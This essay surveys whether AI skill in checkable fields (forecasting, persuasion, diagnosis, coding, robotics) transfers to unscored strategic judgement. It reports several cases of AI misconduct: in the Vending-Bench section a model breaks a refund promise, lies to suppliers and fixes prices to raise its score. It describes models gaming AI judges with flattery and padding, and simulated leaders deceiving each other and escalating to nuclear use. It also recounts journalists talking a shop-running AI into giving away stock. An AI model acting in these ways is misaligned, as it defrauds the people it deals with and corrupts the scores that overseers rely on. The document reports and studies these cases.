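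Speed is another difficulty. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, imagines countries whose AI advisers exchange dozens of moves a day, too quickly for leaders to follow. Leaders could insist on approving every move, but they would then lose much of the speed that AI gave them. Mazarr also cites evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people faced with a tiring and uncertain problem hand their judgement over to a model. A government that did this would keep its formal authority, but the model would in effect make its decisions.

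### Confining AI to science and engineering

Some AI safety researchers have proposed limiting AI to technical work. Evan Hubinger has discussed "STEM AI", an approach in which developers train a system only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and try to keep it from modelling people at all. An AI that doesn't represent what people believe would have difficulty deceiving or manipulating them.

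*Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, makes a broader case for caution about designs that learn models of human values or behaviour. One of its several reasons is that people can use their own preferences as an independent check on a system that has never modelled those preferences. If the system has learned to predict what they will approve of, their approval is much weaker evidence that it is safe. MIRI, the AI safety organisation where Garrabrant worked, summarised the proposal in its *February 2019 Newsletter* as giving priority to "approaches that work well in the absence of human models."

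Critics reply that such a system would perform much worse. An engineer designing a hospital, a phone or a battle tank has to think about the people who will use it. Developers would also struggle to compete with rivals whose models can do everything. The leading models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they already model people extensively.

Hubinger raises two further objections. A STEM AI couldn't help with research on aligning AI with human values, because that requires thinking about humans. It could also make powerful technology, including the means to build more dangerous AI, widely available without making anyone better at controlling it. Its developers might reduce this danger by focusing on technologies that would help with alignment, such as emulating a human brain in software, but nobody knows how well that would work.

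For an actor seeking dominance, a STEM AI would do the work of a very capable engineering department. It could design many weapons, but people would have to judge which of them would frighten an enemy into negotiating and which into attacking.

### How well AI does on tasks that need judgement

AI is already better at some kinds of judgement than these proposals assume. Several of these kinds of judgement can be scored, though each score leaves out something a strategist would care about.

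| Task | Available score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Accuracy once the outcome is known | What would have followed a different decision |
| Persuasion | Change in people's stated views | Whether they act on them |
| Crisis games | The result under the game's rules | Whether real leaders behave that way |
| Negotiation | Value of the deal | Effects on later deals |
| Running a business | Profit | Damage that hasn't yet reached the accounts |

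The studies below used models from early 2026 or before, so the best models of December 2026 may do considerably better.

Forecasting is the kind of judgement that can be scored most reliably. On the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, people and models estimate the probability of future events. Their Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. If the models' past progress continued in a straight line, they would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

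A system built by the start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a forecasting tournament in the summer of 2025. Accurate forecasts would help a strategist, but most of the tournament's questions concern events that the forecaster can't influence. A president choosing between a blockade and an offer of talks needs to know how a rival would respond to each, but only the forecast for the chosen option can be scored.

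AI has matched or beaten people at persuasion in short conversations. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human volunteers could steer people towards right or wrong answers in an online quiz. Quiz-takers followed the model's suggestions about eight percentage points more often than the humans', even though the human persuaders could earn a bonus for success.

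Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger trial, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Additional training raised the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, which suggests that persuasion is partly checkable. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. These results matter for elections and fraud but are weaker evidence about diplomacy, because a foreign minister has advisers and strong interests, and knows that a rival's AI works for the rival.

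Simulated crises give less reassuring results. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of nuclear powers against one another in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender or make a real concession. The models reasoned skilfully about their opponents' beliefs and often deceived them. In informal trials with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, Mazarr likewise found that even models aware of the danger of escalation could be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal.

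It is hard to say whether the models in these games showed bad judgement. They may have detected that the crises were simulated and nobody would die, and a player trying to win a game has less reason for restraint than a real president. There have also been too few real nuclear crises to calibrate the results against.

Negotiation is easier to score when the terms have agreed values. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) reports on an international competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then conducted about 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a large share of the value. In 2022, Meta's AI system Cicero negotiated with people in 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal, and ranked in the top 10% of those who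 played more than one game. But Diplomacy has seven players, fixed rules and a clear winner, so developers can run it as often as they like, whereas real alliances can last for decades and each side remembers how the other behaved.

Running a business takes longer and combines many small judgements. Vending-Bench, by Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine. In the first version, published in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried it. But every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered. In a harder version that simulates a year, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

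Real customers were more difficult than those in the simulation, who didn't try to take advantage of the shopkeeper. When Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month in 2025, the model sold goods below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and lost money. Later versions, with better tools and a second AI as manager, mostly made a profit. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal then tried the system in their newsroom, talked it into giving away its stock, including a games console, and left it more than $1,000 in debt.

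Higher profits didn't always mean better judgement. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6 had promised a simulated customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, lied to suppliers about competing offers, and arranged with rival machines to fix prices. All of this raised its score. A real company that behaved this way might also do well for a year, then lose its customers and face action from competition authorities.

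## Whether skill spreads beyond checkable domains

AI has already come close to the best human forecasters and matched people at persuasion, so the assumption that it is superhuman only in checkable domains may not hold for long. Toner asks two questions about how it could fail: how many other kinds of work developers can learn to grade automatically, and how much training on graded work improves a model at everything else, an effect called transfer. If either goes far enough, actors with the most computing power will no longer depend on people for judgement.

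### Grading answers that rules can't check

Simple rules cannot verify many exam answers, even in mathematics. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that rules could verify about 60% of the answers to real exam questions in mathematics and 45% across a wide range of subjects. For example, a rule that looks for "myocardial infarction" will reject "heart attack".

They use a second AI model as a judge. The judge sees the question, the end of the trained model's answer and an expert's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. With 20,000 training questions, a small model trained this way scored 30.8% on a test covering many subjects, compared with 26.2% for one trained with rules. With 100,000 questions, the score rose to 35.0% with the judge but fell to 16.9% with rules.

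Other questions have many good answers. For these, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics, which are lists of marking criteria like those that examiners use. Their method has four steps:

1. A strong model reads a question and a good reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
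3. A judge model marks each answer against the criteria.
4. Training makes answers with high marks more likely.

In one version, an answer's mark is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, pitfalls 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind and an answer misses only the important one, its mark is 2.2/2.9, or 76%. In another version, which worked better overall, the judge sees the whole list and gives a single mark out of ten.

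Gunjal and colleagues tested the method on medical conversations. A model trained on a judge's plain mark out of ten scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written without a reference answer raised the score to 32.0%. With a rubric based on a reference answer, the model scored 35.9%, about the same as with rubrics written by doctors.

A third approach, from *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses no judge. The model writes out its reasoning, and the method measures how probable that reasoning makes a known good answer. If one line of reasoning gives the good answer a probability of 20% and another gives it 5%, training favours the first. The method maximises the average logarithm of these probabilities, which in this example corresponds to a probability of 10%. That figure can never exceed the true average,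 here 12.5%, so raising it raises the guaranteed minimum for the true average. The method worked as well as ordinary checking on mathematics with short answers, and better on data that included long proofs, which rules can't check.

Models can game all of these scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the tricks that work on AI judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model against one judge and then grading its answers with three leading models. Using a stronger judge in training reduced the cheating but did not end it. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges using it preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. With the likelihood method, reasoning can score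 well by imitating the style of the reference answer, and a correct proof that takes a different route may score badly.

A more basic limit is that these methods learn from what people, or models trained on people's writing, already consider good. That is enough to make a model a competent doctor, and perhaps a very good one, but it helps less in producing a superhuman strategist, because nobody can write the reference answers. A rubric for naval plans written by Holtzendorff's staff in 1916 would have rewarded sinking more merchant ships, even though doing so helped bring the United States into the war.

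### Diagnosis in a simulated clinic

Medicine shows how far developers can get by building a checker for a field that lacks one. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

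Microsoft had described the basic method in 2025. One AI model holds the notes of a published case and reveals a finding only when the diagnostician asks for it. If the diagnostician orders a test that the real doctors didn't run, the model invents a plausible result. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one. A developer can run thousands of such cases in parallel, which no hospital could allow with real patients.

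The simulation leaves out much of a doctor's work. The diagnostician doesn't have to notice that a patient is grey and sweating, feel an abdomen, or work out that someone is lying about how much they drink. Every journal case also has a diagnosis that experts found interesting enough to publish. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a certain rare disease, and that an AI recognises it 83% of the time but also suspects it in 2% of patients who don't have it. Among 1,000 patients, it would suspect the disease in about 21, about 20 of whom would not have it. Their doctors would have to decide how many unpleasant tests to give them.

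Treatment choices are harder to score than diagnoses, because nobody learns how the same patient would have done on a different drug. Even so, the gap between 83% and 36% is large enough that the AI would probably be very useful to a doctor who saw the patient in person. Medicine is now partly checkable, and the AI is already better than generalists at the part Microsoft could score.

### Robots and driverless cars

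Simulation can also teach physical skills. A simulated robot can fall over a million times without damage, and developers can run thousands of copies at once. To prepare it for the real world, they vary the friction, weights and lighting at random so that it can't rely on any one setting. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to teach a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, with the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. The real hand still failed on four out of five of the hardest scrambles.

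Researchers at the University of Zurich trained a drone mainly in simulation, and in 2023 it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Drone racing suits this method because lap time is a clear score and engineers can model a drone's flight accurately. Folding wet laundry or repairing a tank in mud is much harder to simulate, so a robot for those jobs would need more real-world practice, which compute can't speed up.

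Driverless cars have a good score and years of practice on real roads. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough for this to be strong evidence, though the analysis is Waymo's own.

Deaths are too rare for the same test. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, or about three for every 270 million. A fleet exactly as dangerous as average human drivers would still have one death or none over that distance about one time in six. Measuring a moderate difference in the death rate would take billions of miles.

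Unusual situations can also stop a service with an excellent average record. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune.

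Military planners would face a worse version of this problem because an enemy, unlike roadworks, can adapt to what the machine has learned. The enemy will look for situations that the machine handles badly and create more of them.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

The second of Toner's questions matters most for work that nobody can simulate or grade. A model trained on mathematics learns to notice mistakes, go back and try another approach, which ought to help with many other problems. Toner saw some signs of this transfer in 2025, but pointed out that researchers had no good way to predict how far it would extend.

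*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 open-weight models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 tests in mathematics, coding, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the domains they were trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. Results elsewhere varied widely, with one model gaining 24 points and three losing more than 20. Twelve of the 18 got worse outside their training domains, but eight also got worse within them, so some of these results may reflect poor training more than a lack of transfer.

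In a more controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues then trained copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems in mathematics, coding, or subjects such as medicine and law. Training on mathematics helped with coding, but training on either one didn't help with the third group. The copy trained on the third group improved at mathematics but got worse at the subjects it had trained on, perhaps because law and medicine have less in common with each other than algebra has with programming.

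Results also depend on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models of similar size on the same 48,000 mathematics problems (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026). The table shows some of their scores before and after training.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14% → 33% | 26% → 28% |
| Planning | 54% → 66% | 69% → 65% |
| Science questions | 42% → 46% | 37% → 33% |
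| Using software tools | 31% → 23% | 43% → 53% |
| Following instructions | 66% → 60% | 69% → 68% |

The same training had opposite effects on the two models' performance in planning, science and tool use. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) had reported that similar training helped Qwen3-14B with other tasks, but that result evidently doesn't apply to every model.

Cheng and colleagues explain this by treating each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Training makes the strategies that worked on the practice problems more common, and this carries over more strongly to new problems that look more similar to the model. In the simplest case, if training multiplies the odds of using a strategy on a practice problem by some factor, it multiplies the odds on a new problem by that factor raised to the power c, where c measures the similarity. Suppose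 a model starts out equally likely to use algebra or trial and error on both problems, and training changes the odds on the practice problem to 9 to 1 in favour of algebra. If c is 0.5, the odds on the new problem become 3 to 1. The chance of choosing the right strategy there rises from 50% to 75% if only algebra works, but falls to 25% if only trial and error works.

This narrowing of strategies matters to an actor that has the computing power to make many attempts, because training on checkable problems can remove some of the variety that makes repeated attempts worthwhile. In a separate test that allowed one attempt per problem, mathematics training raised Qwen's success rate on AIME 2024 from about 16% to 33%. With 1,024 attempts, the untrained model solved 90% of the problems and the trained one 83%. The gap is only two problems out of 30, though, and on a puzzle about moving boxes the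 trained model did much better even with 1,024 attempts.

### Telling transfer from pretraining

A model that improves at law after training on mathematics may have learned something new, or the training may have drawn out ability it already had from pretraining. The difference matters for forecasting because gains from drawing out existing ability will run out.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies were trained on mathematics, scored by an automatic checker, and others on ordinary conversation, scored by a model that predicts which answers people prefer. Scores on a standard mathematics test rose from 71.6% to 79.8% after training on mathematics and to 79.2% after training on conversation. The conversation training gave no feedback on whether answers were correct, so much of the improvement it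 produced probably came from ability the model already had.

Transfer in the other direction, from mathematics to conversation, was weaker. On one test of conversation, the original model won 4% of comparisons with a reference model. It won 30% after mathematics training and 61% after conversation training. On another test the figures were 27%, 64% and 79%. Training on mathematics with a checker therefore produced about 45% to 70% of the gain from training on conversation. That is a large share for a model that had practised only competition problems, but pleasing a judge in a short conversation is very different from managing an alliance.

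Other experiments suggest that pretraining matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to a small model's pretraining made later reinforcement learning much more effective on hard mathematics. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning mostly restored skills that a model had lost in an earlier stage of training. Comparing this year's commercial models with last year's can't separate these effects, because companies change the pretraining, the graded tasks and much else at once.

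### Larger models and longer tasks

Most of these models had 14 billion parameters or fewer and answered short questions. Two studies by Surge AI, a company that sells training data, used larger models on longer tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 coding tasks. The model improved on all six outside coding tests. One of these tests involves building complete software systems, some of which would take an expert up to 400 hours. The model completed one of its 20 tasks before the training and five after, although none of the training tasks was nearly as long.

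The trained model had apparently learned better working habits. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly everything, but it put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model checked its work against the whole specification and passed all the tests. A careful planner or lawyer needs the same habit, but Mehta and colleagues tested only on coding.

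*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used training and test domains that were further apart. The researchers trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks, such as comparing contracts and arranging calendars, none of which involved software engineering. The model's score on a difficult coding test rose by 5.8 percentage points. The model also repeated less of what it read, and the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled.

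This is better evidence that broad skills can transfer than any result on short questions. But a program graded the office tasks, so the transfer was from one checkable domain to another. The strategic question depends on transfer to work that has no checker, which is also the hardest kind of transfer to measure. None of the leading companies seems to have published a controlled experiment on it using its best models.

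### Walls that may be slow progress

Some researchers think AI is improving steadily at hard-to-check work and that people overlook this because they judge the results as either usable or useless. Suppose a project is useful only if it meets all 20 of its requirements, and an AI has the same independent chance of meeting each one. The AI could get much better at meeting each requirement and still usually fail to produce a useful project.

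| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of a usable project |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Someone who looked only at finished projects would see almost no progress between the first two rows and a sudden breakthrough across the last three. Similarly, Mehta and colleagues found that the original Kimi model's median failed attempt on one coding benchmark passed 86% of the tests for the feature it was meant to build.

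Partial progress can also make a task trainable. If every attempt is hopeless, a grader has nothing to reward, but once some attempts are half right, the grader can use a rubric to pick them out. A task may therefore seem impossible to check only because models are still bad at it. This argument is convincing for research projects and software, where an expert can list most of the requirements. It is less convincing for a peace negotiation, where the rubric may omit a requirement that nobody thinks of until the talks have failed.

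Others expect the gaps to last until developers close each one with training. On this view, pretraining gives a model broad but moderate ability, and reinforcement learning adds much greater ability in the skills it covers. When a model faces a new kind of problem, it has only the moderate ability to draw on. Larger pretraining runs raise that level, but suitable human text is running out. The results of Hu and colleagues fit this view better than those of Ritchie and colleagues do.

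Toner's own guess combines the two views. Automatic grading would spread to a few more domains, covering a small proportion of what people want AI to do. The resulting models would then need only hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples to become excellent at many other things. It was unclear whether one set of examples would cover something as broad as managing an online business, or whether booking a flight and scheduling a meeting would each need their own set.

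Even the narrower version would be affordable. If an expert needs 20 hours at $150 an hour to write a task, a set of 1,700 tasks costs about $5 million. Sets for 1,000 fields would cost about $5 billion, a tenth of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. Developers will therefore run out of fields in which experts can write good tasks before they run out of money.

### How long a confined advantage could last

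If skill spreads easily, the period in which AI is superhuman only in checkable domains will be short. The actor with the most compute could then get better strategic advice as a by-product of training on mathematics and code, and human judgement would no longer limit how well it used its other advantages. AI could also do more of the economy's work, so a technical lead would be worth more. But rivals with open-weight models a few months behind would soon gain the same skills.

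If a model needs separate training for each skill it lacks, compute matters less and good examples matter more. An army with detailed records of thousands of recent drone attacks might train a better tactical model than a much richer company could. Ukraine would have this advantage over most larger countries. An actor with a lot of compute could pay experts to write training tasks, but it couldn't buy experience of a kind of war that nobody has fought.

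Patel forecasts expert-level AI by 2030, and Erdil forecasts full automation around 2040. If the truth is somewhere between them, AI will remain worse than the best people at some important work for roughly another 4 to 14 years. One company usually leads another by only a few months, so an actor would need many successive leads to stay ahead throughout that period.

The boundary will probably move unevenly during that time. Diagnosis has already partly crossed it, and much office work should follow, because people can judge the results fairly quickly. Decisions about war and alliances are likely to be among the last, because they are hard to score. A government could find it hard to tell when its AI had become better than its own strategists, and even harder to tell whether a rival's had.
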